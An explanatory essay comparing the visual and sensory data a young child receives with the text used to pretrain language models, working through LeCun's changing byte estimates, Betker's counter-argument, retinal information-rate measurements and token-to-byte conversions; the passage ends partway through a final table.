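# A young child's sensory data compared with the text that trains language models

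## What is being compared, and what is it meant to prove?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from more text than a person could read in thousands of lifetimes. A young child learns to talk and to move around a furnished room from a modest amount of speech and a continuous flow of sight, sound and touch. Several researchers have estimated and compared the two amounts of data. Some conclude that the models learn inefficiently. Others, above all the computer scientist Yann LeCun, conclude that text alone will never produce human-level artificial intelligence. The result of the comparison depends almost entirely on the unit, because the child has received a tiny fraction of what the model has when the data is counted in words, but as much or more when it is counted in bytes.

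### Bits, tokens and pretraining

A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Eight bits make a byte, which has 256 possible values, and a computer usually uses one byte to store an English letter. Bits and bytes measure how much space a signal takes up, or the most that a channel could carry. They don't measure what anyone learns from the signal. A page of random letters takes up as many bytes as a page of a physics textbook.

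Language models process text as tokens rather than individual letters. Tokens are words or pieces of words from a fixed list, and each averages about three quarters of an English word. A computer stores a token as its number on that list. Two bytes, or 16 bits, are enough to number a list of 65,536 (2¹⁶) entries, which is probably why LeCun uses two bytes per token in his calculation.

A model's training corpus is the text it is trained on, and pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. During pretraining, the model receives a passage from the corpus and estimates how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters (the internal numbers that determine its output, often billions of them) to give the token that did come next a slightly higher probability. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. Nobody has to label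 the text, because the right answer is always the next token in it. This is a form of self-supervised learning, in which a model learns by predicting hidden or future parts of its own input.

Sample efficiency is how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. If two students get the same mark in the same exam and one did a tenth of the exercises, that student was more sample-efficient. Comparing children with language models in this way requires deciding what counts as data and what counts as the test of performance, and people who make the comparison often decide neither.

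### The same child in words and in bytes

The word-count comparison sets the words a child hears or reads against the words in a training corpus. The psychologist Michael Frank (2023) puts a soft upper bound of about a million words a month on the speech around a child, or about 60 million by the age of five. OpenAI trained GPT-3, its 2020 model, on 5 × 10¹¹ tokens, which is roughly 6,000 times as many words as the child's total. Corpora have since grown, and the 2 × 10¹³ words that LeCun now takes as typical are more than 300,000 times the child's total.

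No plausible count of the words a child hears closes a gap of that size. In *AI Learning Efficiency*, a page on Wellesley College's computer science site, the writer supposes that a child hears 100 words a minute for twelve hours a day until the age of four. Even this estimate, which the writer calls ludicrously high, yields only 105 million words. The writer concludes that language models are not on the way to becoming a general intelligence, because a general intelligence would learn more efficiently than they do.

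The byte comparison sets the number of bytes a child receives through the senses against the number of bytes of text in a training corpus. It is nearly always about vision. By this measure, the child receives as many bytes as the corpus contains, or more, though the margin has changed a good deal over time.

Both sums can be right, since they count different things. People who say that children get by on very little data assume that what a child sees does not count as data for the task in question, while people who say that children get more data than any model assume that it does. The better assumption surely depends on the task, and a single figure for "how much data a child has" hides that dependence. Seeing the kitchen presumably does little to help a child learn the past tense of irregular verbs, and hearing talk does little to help a child learn to catch a ball.

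### LeCun's calculation in 2024

LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the best-known prize in computer science, for work on the neural networks that underlie current AI. He was Meta's chief AI scientist for years and is now executive chairman of AMI Labs, which he founded to build an alternative to language models. This gives him a commercial interest in the argument, though he was making it well before the company existed.

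LeCun (2024) put the whole calculation on one slide in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture he gave at Harvard that March. For the text, he took a corpus of 10¹³ tokens at two bytes each, or 2 × 10¹³ bytes. That corpus holds about 7.5 × 10¹² words, which would take a person 170,000 years to read at 250 words a minute for eight hours a day.

On the child's side, a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or eleven hours a day. That is 5.8 × 10⁷ seconds. The optic nerves, which run from the eyes to the brain, have about a million fibres each, so two million in all, and LeCun took each fibre to carry about 10 bytes per second. The eyes then deliver 20 million bytes (20 megabytes) every second, and the product is

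16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2,000,000 fibres × 10 bytes ≈ 1.1 × 10¹⁵ bytes.

The child's total is 55 times the model's, which the slide rounds to "50 times more data". LeCun added that the child overtakes the model after 300 hours. That is about right, since at 20 megabytes per second a child receives the model's total of 2 × 10¹³ bytes in a million seconds, or 278 hours. At that rate, a baby awake for as many hours a day as the average four-year-old would pass the model's total in less than a month.

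In an interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*), he gave the same figures and inferred that people take in far more information through the senses than through language, and that most of what they know comes from observing the real world and interacting with it. The second claim does not follow from the first, because a security camera also takes in a great many bytes without gaining knowledge from them. The argument needs a further premise about what the learner does with the input.

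### The ratio falls from 50 to 1

By the following year LeCun had changed nearly all of his estimates. LeCun (2025), in *SSL, JEPA, World Models and the Future of AI*, a seminar at New York University in September, used a corpus three times as large, three bytes per token instead of two, and one byte per second per nerve fibre instead of ten. LeCun (2026), in *World Models*, a lecture at Brown University in April, kept those values.

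| | LeCun, March 2024 | LeCun, September 2025 | LeCun, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the corpus | 1.0 × 10¹³ | 3.0 × 10¹³ | 3.0 × 10¹³ |
| Bytes per token | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Bytes of text | 2.0 × 10¹³ | 0.9 × 10¹⁴ | 0.9 × 10¹⁴ |
| Time to read it | 170,000 years | 450,000 years | 400,000 years |
| Bytes per second per fibre | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Bytes seen by age four | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 1.1 × 10¹⁴ | 1.1 × 10¹⁴ |
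| Child's bytes ÷ text bytes | 55 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The ratio fell by a factor of about 45. Ten of that comes from the fibre rate and the remaining four and a half from the corpus (three times the tokens, one and a half times the bytes in each). The slides carry no explanation for either change. The larger corpus is easy to understand, since developers had moved on to larger ones. The third byte per token may reflect longer token lists, whose entries no longer fit into two-byte numbers. The cut in the fibre rate matters most, and it concerns a quantity that physiologists have tried to measure. (The reading times are a side issue, but the 2025 slide has a slip in them. It specifies twelve hours of reading a day, which would give about 300,000 years; 450,000 fits a day of eight hours. The 2026 slide has nine hours and is consistent.)

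LeCun has repeated the new figures outside his lectures. In *AI for the Real World*, an interview for an investor in AMI Labs, he gave Gamble the same calculation, with one byte per second per fibre and about 10¹⁴ bytes each for the child and the text. Economist Writing Every Day's *Meta AI Chief Yann LeCun Notes Limits of Large Language Models* quotes him putting the optic nerve at about a megabyte per second. This is the same rate per fibre, applied to the million fibres of one eye. Over 16,000 hours, one eye gives 0.6 × 10¹⁴ bytes and two give 1.1 × 10¹⁴, both of which round to 10¹⁴. The blogger introduces the quotation as showing that humans process vastly more data than the largest models, although its figures for the two are equal.

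The conclusion stayed the same as the numbers changed. In the Harvard lecture, the slide was neutrally titled "Data bandwidth and volume: LLM vs child" (LLM stands for large language model). By the Brown lecture, the child's advantage had shrunk from fiftyfold to almost nothing, but the title was "Why Human-Level AI Requires Real-World Data". Gamble quotes him as saying right after the calculation, "We're never going to get to human-level AI by just training on text."

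If a ratio of 50 was evidence that text cannot suffice, a ratio of 1.2 ought to be much weaker evidence, and a modestly larger corpus would exceed the child's sensory data. Nobody expects that LeCun would then say text suffices after all, so the size of the ratio can't be a premise of his argument, or at least not one he relies on.

The comparison works better as a reply to the intuition that text which would take 400,000 years to read must contain everything worth knowing. A child who cannot yet read has already taken in roughly the same number of bytes through the eyes. Rough equality is enough for this purpose, and the point would hold fairly well even if the child had taken in only a tenth as many bytes as the model. This removes one reason to think that text is enough, but it does not show that text is insufficient.

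The reading time also introduces a separate quantity, bandwidth, the rate at which data arrives. On LeCun's recent figures, a reader takes in about 19 bytes of text a second, while the eyes deliver 2 million, some 100,000 times as many. This gap would remain huge after almost any correction to the fibre rate, but it applies to human readers. A model in pretraining does not read at 250 words a minute, and how slowly people read does not affect what the corpus contains.

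### The premises behind the conclusion

If the ratio does not support LeCun's argument, other claims must. In *Model Distillation* (2025), the data scientist Tho Le summarizes three of them in notes that use the 2024 figures: text is too scarce for learning how the world works; it is also too low in bandwidth; and video, although more redundant than text, has exactly the redundancy that self-supervised learning needs. LeCun's talks and interviews supply the rest. Someone could accept any of these claims and reject the others.

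The claim that text is scarce depends on how much text exists. In 2024 LeCun described 10¹³ tokens as basically all the publicly available text on the internet. Eighteen months later he gave three times that as the typical corpus on a slide, so either the estimate of the supply was low or developers had found text beyond it. Video is still far more plentiful. LeCun notes on each of his slides that people upload 16,000 hours of video to YouTube every 30 minutes, so one day of uploads equals the waking hours of 48 early childhoods. But a limited supply of text matters only if a model needs more than there is, which scarcity alone cannot show.

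The argument depends mostly on a separate claim about content, that text leaves out much of the physical world. LeCun asked Fridman to imagine a water bottle turned through 90 degrees. People can picture the result, and he holds that picturing it has nothing to do with words. More recently, at a conference in Paris, he used the example of a dropped bottle, which everybody knows will fall and perhaps splash. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* reports his view that a model misses most of this if it knows the world through text, or through images turned into tokens and mixed with text. The idea has some merit, because writers seldom spell out what every reader already knows. But counting bytes neither supports nor undermines it, because a corpus far larger than a child's visual input could leave out how bottles fall, and a far smaller one could include it.

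In 2024, Fridman suggested that language is already compressed, so a byte of it may hold much more than a byte of visual data, and that text might hold enough wisdom for a system to construct a model of the physical world. (How far visual data can be compressed is also disputed.) LeCun replied, without giving numbers, that philosophers and cognitive scientists are divided over whether intelligence needs grounding in some reality. He said he firmly believes it does, though that reality could be simulated, and that the environment is much richer than anything language can express. This is a respectable position, but the byte comparison seemed to be an argument for it, and LeCun's reply defends the comparison by assuming the position is true.

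The redundancy LeCun refers to is the part of a signal that one can predict from the rest of it. A film of a ball rolling behind a sofa is highly redundant, because each frame is nearly the same as the last and the ball comes out where its speed and direction suggest. A self-supervised learner learns from such regularities, and it would find none in a string of coin tosses. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), an interview with the computer scientist and Google executive James Manyika, LeCun described the hope that had kept him working on video for a decade before the success of language models. He hoped that a system that learned to predict what happens next in a film would have to work out that the world has three dimensions and that objects move independently of each other.

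In the same interview he acknowledges that self-supervised learning turned out to be much harder from video than from text, and he told Gamble that he had essentially failed for the first ten years. The difficulty was that video contains many details nobody could predict, such as the weave of a carpet before the camera has turned towards it, and a system that has to predict every pixel uses its capacity on those details. His present approach trains a model to predict an abstract summary of the scene and ignore the rest. This history complicates the premise, because machines have so far learned most readily by prediction from text, the medium he considers poor. Plentiful redundant data helps only a learner that can exploit it, and the child may be able to do so for reasons unrelated to the number of bytes.

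If all of these premises are true, they support the conclusion that a model trained on text alone will fall short. They don't show that language models in general will, because developers now train many of them on images and other media as well. One commenter on *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that a fair comparison between sighted people and leading models would have to add the models' visual training data to the text. LeCun has further reasons, concerning prediction and planning, for thinking that adding images will not fix the design. Those reasons don't depend on the byte comparison, and they lead him to treat language models as an off-ramp on the road to human-level AI.

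### A similar sum with a different moral

The AI researcher James Betker made a version of the byte comparison before LeCun's Harvard lecture, but for a different purpose. Betker (2023), in *On the efficiency of human intelligence*, was annoyed by the claim that a three-year-old is much more data-efficient than a language model. He began with Llama 65B, which Meta trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. At 16 bits per token, that is 22.4 trillion bits. A child awake for twelve hours a day has about 47 million waking seconds in three years. Dividing the bits by the seconds gives about 474 kilobits per second.

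The figure of 474 kilobits per second is a break-even rate, not an estimate of what the senses deliver. A child who receives more than that has had more raw data than Llama 65B. Betker argued that the senses easily exceed this rate. He estimated 160 kilobits per second for hearing, 4 megabits for touch (from four million receptors, each either on or off) and 26 gigabits for vision (treating the eye as something like a 576-megapixel camera). He called all this "pretty pie in the sky". That description fits the vision figure, which is over 160 times LeCun's 2024 figure for the optic nerves and over 1,600 times his current one, because it counts what might fall on the eye rather than what the nerve could pass on. Betker did say that the brain probably perceives only a small fraction of it, and that a small fraction would be enough.

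Betker concluded that a three-year-old has very likely had as much training data as the model, so the child's abilities do not prove that the model learns badly. LeCun agrees that the child is not short of data, but he takes this as a reason to stop relying on text. The byte count is compatible with both conclusions because it does not measure how much either learner gets out of a byte, or show which abilities the two are supposed to share.

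Betker's break-even rate rises with the size of the corpus. For the 3 × 10¹³ tokens on LeCun's recent slides, it is about 10 megabits per second, up from 474 kilobits, even if each token still takes only 16 bits. At LeCun's current rate of 16 megabits per second for both eyes together, the child receives about 34 times as much data as Llama 65B was trained on, but only 1.6 times as much as the newer corpus contains. At three bytes per token, the two amounts are nearly equal. A two- or threefold change in the rate assumed for each nerve fibre would therefore decide which is larger.

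## How many bytes does a child's eye send to the brain?

LeCun first put the optic nerve's rate at ten bytes per second per fibre, and later at one. Physiologists' recordings from animals favour the lower figure. It is less obvious that the optic nerve is the right place to count. Light falls on more than 100 million receptors in each eye, about a million fibres carry the signal out, and the person might be typing ten letters a second in response. The estimated rate of information falls by a factor of about 100 million between the receptors and the typing, so a figure for the bytes a child has seen means little unless we know where they were counted.

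### What the light receptors could carry

The retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, has about 100 million rods, which work in dim light, and about 6 million cones, which we use for almost all everyday vision. A cone turns light into a smoothly varying voltage. Zheng and Meister calculated how much information that voltage could carry in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024). The voltage has a range of about 100 millivolts and varies by about 1 millivolt when the same light falls on the cone again, so a cone can signal about 100 distinguishable levels. Its bandwidth is about 20 hertz, which means the signal can change about 20 times a second.

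The Shannon-Hartley theorem gives the most that a noisy channel of this kind can carry. One multiplies the bandwidth by the logarithm of the ratio between signal power and noise power. Power grows with the square of the voltage, so the ratio here is 100², and the result is

20 × log₂(100²) ≈ 270 bits per second.

Six million cones then give 1.6 billion bits per second for one eye, which Zheng and Meister round to 10⁹. The value for a single cone is plausible, since *Fly Photoreceptors Demonstrate Energy-Information Trade-Offs in Neural Coding* reports measured rates of just over 200 bits per second in the photoreceptors of a fruit fly and about 1,000 in the larger ones of a blowfly.

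Multiplying by 6 million is more questionable, because the product is a capacity, the rate a channel reaches with ideal input. For cones, that would be bright, high-contrast light flickering quickly and differently at every point. A white wall sends nearly the same light to thousands of neighbouring cones, and that light changes little over time. Zheng and Meister note in an appendix that people and single neurons rarely run at capacity. So 10⁹ is an upper limit, and the rate for a child looking around a living room is probably far lower.

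### Getting bits out of spikes

Other cells in the retina compare and combine the signals from cones and rods and pass the results to the retinal ganglion cells, whose fibres form the optic nerve. A ganglion cell sends spikes, brief electrical pulses that are all much alike, so the information they carry is in their timing.

The most widely used measurement comes from guinea pigs. In *How Much the Eye Tells the Brain*, Koch, McLean and colleagues (2006) placed guinea-pig retina on a grid of electrodes that recorded many cells at once, and recorded other cells one at a time. They exposed the retina to films of natural scenes with four kinds of motion: the eye's quick jumps between points, the streaming of a scene past a moving animal, the movement of objects, and the slight jitter of an eye holding still. They played each 20- to 27-second film 60 to 100 times.

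The repetition is what makes it possible to separate signal from noise. The team cut each recording into steps of 5 milliseconds and wrote a 1 for a step with a spike and a 0 for a step without. Eight steps in a row make a "word" such as 00100000, which covers 40 milliseconds. A cell that used many different words about equally often over the film would have a high entropy, the average number of bits needed to record which word came next. If p is the share of the time that a given word turns up, the entropy is

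H = −Σ p log₂ p,

where the sum runs over all the words.

Some of that variety is unrelated to the film. The picture 12 seconds in, for example, is the same on every run, so any differences between the words the cell produces at that moment are noise. Koch and colleagues calculated the entropy of those differences and subtracted it from the total. The result is the information rate, which measures the part of the cell's activity that depends on the film.

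They also calculated the most that a cell could send at its average firing rate if its spikes had no noise and no pattern. For a cell that fires 8 times a second, the chance of a spike in any 5-millisecond step is 0.04, and the formula gives a limit of about 48 bits per second. Across all their cells, the total entropy was 91 per cent of the limit and the noise was 65 per cent, leaving 26 per cent as information, or about 13 bits per second for the example cell.

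### From 875,000 bits to 10 million

The team identified seven types of ganglion cell, with mean rates from 6 to 13 bits per second. The rate depended much more on the type of cell than on the kind of motion in the film. "Brisk-transient" cells, which fire short, precisely timed bursts, had the highest rate. A guinea-pig eye has about 6,000 of them among its 100,000 ganglion cells, and at 13 bits per second each, they send 78,000 bits per second in total. For each of the other types, Koch and colleagues estimated the number of cells from the area of retina each cell covers and how much those areas overlap. About 30 per cent of the fibres belonged to types they had not identified. They assigned each of these fibres 9 bits per second, the average for slower cells that they had recorded but could not classify. Their estimate for the whole eye was about 875,000 bits per second. Nearly two thirds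 of that came from the slower cells, because there are so many of them.

For humans, the paper gives only a comparison. With about a million ganglion cells, the retina would send data at roughly the rate of an Ethernet connection. Live Science put this at roughly 10 million bits per second, based on ten times the cells. The unrounded figure is 8.75 million bits per second for one eye, or 8.75 bits (1.1 bytes) per second for each fibre, which is very close to the one byte per second on LeCun's recent slides.

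Zheng and Meister estimate a rate over ten times higher for the same nerve. They assume a million fibres, each driven by strong stimuli to 50 spikes a second, and allow 2 bits per spike, which gives 100 million bits per second "or less". This is also an estimate of capacity. LeCun's older rate of 10 bytes (80 bits) per second per fibre is just under their limit of 100 bits, so his slides changed from roughly what the nerve could carry to roughly what it does carry.

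Applying the guinea pig figure to people assumes that human ganglion cells send as much on average, even though the two retinas have different mixes of cells. Rates vary with species and stimulus. Koch, McLean and colleagues (2004), in *Efficiency of information transmission by retinal ganglion cells*, found 21 bits per second for brisk cells and 13 for sluggish ones. The 2006 paper attributes at least part of the difference between these rates and its own to the 2004 paper's use of white noise, a random flicker without the regularities of real scenes. *Artificial Visual Information Produced by Retinal Prostheses* reports 1.8 to 3 bits per second in rabbits shown flashing spots. Natural films are surely a better guide to a child's day than white noise or flashing spots, but a human average of 4 or 20 bits per second would not be very surprising.

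A retina in a dish may also behave differently from one in a living animal. *Awake responses suggest inefficient dense coding in the mouse retina* compares the two in mice. The rate per cell was similar, with a median of 7.5 bits per second in awake mice and 6.2 in the dish. But in awake mice the cells fired far more often, 34 times a second on average, and each spike carried only about 0.3 bits, far below the rule of 2 bits per spike. If human cells behave the same way, 50 spikes a second would carry about 15 bits, and Zheng and Meister's estimate for the nerve would drop from 100 million bits per second to 15 million.

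Koch and colleagues also added up the information from each cell as if none of it overlapped. They acknowledge that it does, and that finding the net amount would require measuring the correlations between cells. When two neighbouring cells respond to the same edge, the total counts the edge twice. The overlap can be large. In *High Accuracy Decoding of Dynamical Motion from a Large Retinal Population*, researchers reconstructed the path of a moving bar from the activity of salamander ganglion cells. Accuracy rose quickly with the first few cells and then hardly at all, because each further cell mostly repeated information from the others. There would presumably be less repetition with a busy scene, which contains more information than a single bar. Even so, correcting for overlap can only lower the total.

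Other published figures for this stage are lower. *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task* cites 4.3 million bits per second for the visual system. *The restless brain*, a review of the brain's spontaneous activity, gives figures of 10¹⁰ bits per second arriving at the retina, 10⁶ leaving it, and 10⁴ reaching the layer of the visual cortex that receives the signal from the eyes.

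### Ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister's other figure, about 10 bits per second, is the rate for a whole person. They start with the entropy of everything a person might do in the next second and subtract the part that makes no difference to the task, as Koch's team did with spikes. For example, whether a typist holds a key down for 91 or 92 milliseconds doesn't change the manuscript, so that difference counts as noise.

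An expert typist types 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second. Meister explained the figure to The Transmitter by saying that a typist could produce about 1,000 different strings of letters in the next second, and 1,000 is about 2¹⁰.

Typists don't seem to be limited by their fingers, judging by tasks that separate looking from doing. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solves it without seeing it. Specifying one arrangement of the cube takes about 65 bits, and a record holder studied it for about 5.5 seconds, which gives 11.8 bits per second. A champion who memorized a shuffled deck of 52 cards (226 bits) in 12.74 seconds took in about 18 bits per second. The rate for reading is 28 to 45 bits per second, and the record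 for memorizing binary digits is 5 bits per second. These rates differ by a factor of nearly ten, which is small compared with the factor of 10⁸ between 10 bits per second and the capacity of the cones. Zheng and Meister call that larger factor the "sifting number" and think it may be the largest unexplained number in brain science.

The main criticism is that these tasks leave out most of what a nervous system does. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) reports an objection from the neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski that the limit appears to hold for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement, which engages most of the neurons in the central nervous system. Sauerbrei still called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight", according to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new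 study estimating the human brain's information* (2025). The neuroscientist Anthony Zador, whom Zheng and Meister thank in their acknowledgements, praised the work to Scientific American, but he too described it as a speed limit on conscious thoughts.

Paradromics, which makes brain implants and so has a commercial interest in high data rates, estimates that describing movement takes about 465 bits per second, based on 14 groups of joints with ten positions each, sampled ten times a second (14 × log₂(10) × 10). This treats every combination of positions as equally likely, including many that would make a person fall, and doesn't separate movements that matter to a task from those that don't. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) suggests that much of the complexity of behaviour need not come from deliberate choice, because the structure of the body, lower-level neural control and feedback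 from the senses can supply it. For example, a toddler crossing a room chooses where to go, while reflexes and the mechanics of the leg produce much of the walking motion.

For the child's data, a more important objection is that the brain may learn from all the images it receives, even those the child doesn't attend to. Zheng and Meister answer with an experiment on kittens that grew up surrounded by vertical stripes. Normally, edges at all angles within 180 degrees are about equally common. These kittens saw only angles within a range of about 40 degrees, and their visual cortex partly rewired itself to match. Learning the new range perfectly provides log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits, of information. They argue that other statistics of natural images are just as compact, so learning of this kind adds only a few bits over a lifetime. They conclude that a person who took in 10 bits per second,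 day and night, for 100 years would acquire less than 4 gigabytes.

But the 2 bits measure what the kitten ended up knowing, not how much it had to see to learn it. Whether a coin lands heads 50 or 60 per cent of the time is a single bit of information, but finding out reliably takes a few hundred tosses. A language model's training corpus is likewise far larger than what the model learns from it. So even if Zheng and Meister are right about how little a person retains, 10 bits per second is not the child's counterpart to a corpus. A corpus is input, while the behavioural rate measures how much of the input shows up in what a person does or remembers.

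### Four years of looking

LeCun's 16,000 waking hours are 5.76 × 10⁷ seconds. Multiplying by each rate and dividing by 8 turns it into a total in bytes.

| Where one counts | Bits per second | Bytes in 16,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Cones of one eye, at capacity (Zheng and Meister, rounded) | 10⁹ | 7.2 × 10¹⁵ |
| One optic nerve, at capacity (Zheng and Meister) | 10⁸ | 7.2 × 10¹⁴ |
| Both optic nerves, natural scenes (scaled from Koch and colleagues) | 1.75 × 10⁷ | 1.3 × 10¹⁴ |
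| One optic nerve, natural scenes (scaled from Koch and colleagues) | 8.75 × 10⁶ | 6.3 × 10¹³ |
| Output of the retina (*The restless brain*) | 10⁶ | 7.2 × 10¹² |
| Input layer of the visual cortex (*The restless brain*) | 10⁴ | 7.2 × 10¹⁰ |
| Behaviour (Zheng and Meister) | 10 | 7.2 × 10⁷ |

The top and bottom rows differ by eight orders of magnitude. The bottom row, 72 megabytes, is about the size of two dozen phone photographs. Even that is an overestimate, because the rate comes from expert adults and the child can't speak for part of the four years.

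The optic nerve is the most defensible place to measure how much visual data a child's brain has had to learn from. A count at the cones would include data that the retina discards before it can reach the brain. Further in, the brain has already begun to select and summarize, so a count there would miss some of what it received. The total at the optic nerve is about 10¹⁴ bytes. This could be off by perhaps a factor of ten either way, mostly because of uncertainty about the data rate per fibre and the unknown amount of repetition between cells.

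### Naps, two eyes and blurred sight

A smaller error in the optic-nerve total comes from the estimate of how long a child is awake each day. A child awake for ten hours a day instead of eleven would reach 14,600 waking hours by the age of four, and one awake for twelve would reach 17,500, so the total could be off by about 10 per cent.

Counting both eyes is more awkward, because they see mostly the same things. Each takes in roughly 160 degrees from side to side, and together they cover about 200, so the second eye widens the view by only a quarter. It also adds the slight differences between the two images that help people judge depth. Doubling the figure for one eye gives the amount the nerves transmit, but the second eye adds much less distinct information, probably a quarter or so of the first eye's figure. A count of distinct information would also have to exclude the repetition between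 neighbouring cells within each eye, and nobody has a good number for that in humans.

A newborn's sight is also very blurred, though it sharpens quickly during the first year. Blur removes fine detail that many ganglion cells would otherwise signal. It is unclear how much this lowers the rate, but it can't change the four-year total much. If the eyes sent half as much throughout the first year, the total would fall by an eighth.

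The total is about 5 × 10¹³ bytes with every correction at its lowest (ten waking hours a day, one eye, a blurred first year) and 1.4 × 10¹⁴ bytes, less than three times as much, with every correction at its highest.

### Touch, hearing, smell and taste

Figures for the other senses are older and rougher. Xie and Alanwar trace the most familiar set to the physiologist Manfred Zimmermann, who in the 1980s put vision at 10⁷ bits per second, touch at 10⁶, hearing and smell at 10⁵ each, and taste at 10³. Over 16,000 hours, a child would receive about 7 × 10¹² bytes through touch and about 7 × 10¹¹ through hearing. The senses other than vision total 1.2 million bits per second, about an eighth of the visual rate.

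Zimmermann's is still the only figure for touch across the whole body, apart from Betker's rough count of receptors, which came out four times as high. More recent work has studied single nerve fibres. The smooth skin of one hand has about 17,000 touch-sensitive units, and a single fibre conveys about one bit or less about the direction of a force or the curve of a surface each time the hand touches something. No one seems to have used these numbers to estimate a total.

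Estimates for hearing differ by a factor of ten or more. In the 1950s Homer Jacobson estimated that the ear carries about 8,000 bits per second and a single fibre of the auditory nerve about 0.3. These figures agree fairly well, since the nerve's roughly 31,000 fibres would carry some 9,000 bits per second at that rate. Sound recorded at CD quality takes 705,600 bits per second for one ear, but telephone systems can compress speech to between 4,750 and 23,850 bits per second and keep it intelligible. Whichever estimate is used, the ears, through which a hearing child picks up speech, supply about 1 per cent as many bytes as the eyes or less. On Jacobson's figure, they supply less than 0.1 per cent.

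## How do bytes of vision compare with bytes of text?

A child's optic nerves carry about 10¹⁴ bytes in four years, give or take a factor of ten. The size of a language model's training text in bytes is also hard to estimate, because many developers don't disclose how many tokens they train on, and a token can count as anything from half a byte to four bytes.

### The size of a training corpus

The 10¹³ tokens on LeCun's Harvard slide were a reasonable figure for early 2024. *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun*, a LessWrong post that checks his numbers, lists examples ranging from about 2 trillion tokens for Meta's Llama 2 to 30 trillion in a training dataset that Together AI had released. Published figures for later models include 14.8 trillion for DeepSeek-V3, 15 trillion for Llama 3.1, 36 trillion for Qwen 3 and 40 trillion for Llama 4 Scout.

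These are all open models, which anyone can download. Outsiders mostly have to guess how much data the leading closed models are trained on. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, writes in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that frontier models learn from tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, but he gives no source.

Some of the 40 trillion tokens probably represent pieces of images rather than text. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), by researchers at Meta and Oxford, lists Llama 4 among the models that learn from images from the start of training.

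The number of bytes in a text depends on how its tokens are stored. LeCun originally counted two bytes per token, which is too few for Llama 3. Its vocabulary has about 128,000 entries, so identifying a token takes 17 bits, or three whole bytes. Storing the characters instead takes about four bytes per token, because a token averages about four characters.

The smallest count uses the entropy of the text. Suppose a program predicts each character from everything before it and gives the correct one a probability p. Recording that character takes −log₂ p bits. After a "q", a "u" is almost certain and takes about 0.03 bits, while a character with a one-in-eight chance takes 3 bits. For a good predictor of English, the average is about 1 bit per character, or 4 bits per token. A better predictor might lower it, so a measured value is an upper limit on the entropy. Pretraining a language model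 means lowering this average, measured per token.

| How one counts 4 × 10¹³ tokens | Bits per token | Terabytes |
|---|---|---|
| Letters, one byte each | 32 | 160 |
| Three-byte token numbers | 24 | 120 |
| Two-byte token numbers | 16 | 80 |
| Entropy, at 1 bit per character | 4 | 20 |

A terabyte is 10¹² bytes. The choice of method changes the total by a factor of eight, which is more than the growth in corpus size shown on LeCun's slides.

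### A wall, a page and random noise

Entropy isn't the right measure of how much there is to learn. Take three files of 3,000 bytes each. The first is a picture of a white wall, with one byte per pixel and every pixel the same. The second is a page of English prose. The third records 24,000 coin tosses, eight to a byte.

A compression program can replace the wall with a short instruction to repeat one value 3,000 times. With a good predictor of English, it can shrink the page to about 375 bytes. It can't shrink the coin tosses. Measured by entropy, the coin tosses contain eight times as much information as the page, and the wall contains almost none.

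Suppose a learner tries to predict the next byte in an unlimited supply of each. With the wall, it predicts perfectly after a few bytes and has nothing more to learn. With the coin tosses, it never improves. With the prose, it keeps improving for a very long time as it learns which letters are common, then spelling and grammar, and eventually facts, because knowing some geography helps it predict the word after "Paris is the capital of". We couldn't have identified the prose as the one worth studying from file size or entropy.

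*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) proposes a measure for what is missing. Epiplexity is the amount of structure that an observer with limited computing power can extract from data. It excludes content that remains unpredictable to that observer. For example, an encrypted novel has all the structure of the novel for someone with the key, but looks random to anyone without it. How much there is to learn therefore depends on the learner as well as the data, and the same hour of video could offer a child much more than it offers a current model.

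The paper uses its measure, epiplexity, to help explain why pretraining on text carries over to other tasks more broadly than pretraining on images. That would mean a byte of text is worth more than a byte of image for many purposes. But epiplexity measures how much structure a model extracts, whether or not it helps with a particular task.

### From age twelve back to age four

Samuel Knoche reworked LeCun's 2024 calculation in an appendix to *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, his 2026 post on LessWrong. He extended it to the age of twelve, by which time he estimates that a child has been awake for 2 × 10⁸ seconds. (Tripling LeCun's figure for four years gives 1.73 × 10⁸. Knoche rounds up because older children sleep less.)

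He also changed three inputs. Each nerve fibre now carries about 10 bits per second instead of 80, on the strength of the guinea-pig recordings. The second eye adds only a fifth to the first. The corpus grows to 4 × 10¹³ tokens. The visual total is then

10⁶ fibres × 10 bits per second × 1.2 × 2 × 10⁸ seconds = 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits,

or 300 terabytes. At two bytes per token the corpus takes up 80 terabytes, so the child is ahead by a factor of about 4. At 4 bits per token it contains 20 terabytes, and the factor is 15. LeCun's 2024 inputs would have given about 170 at the same age. Updating the corpus alone lowers that to 43, and the changes to the eye account for the rest of the fall.

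Knoche prefers the ratio of 15 and suggests that hearing, touch, balance and the sense of body position might double it. That estimate looks generous, because in Zimmermann's figures all the senses other than vision add up to only about an eighth of the visual rate. LeCun, however, told Fridman that touch has a bandwidth similar to sight's.

A twelve-year-old has been seeing for three times as long as the four-year-old in LeCun's argument. Over the 16,000 waking hours LeCun assumes for the four-year-old, Knoche's rate of 12 million bits per second gives 6.9 × 10¹⁴ bits, or 86 terabytes. The table divides this total by the size of each of several corpora.

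| Tokens in the corpus | Ratio at 24 bits per token | Ratio at 16 bits per token | Ratio at 4 bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.48 × 10¹³ (DeepSeek-V3) | 1.9 | 2.9 | 12 |
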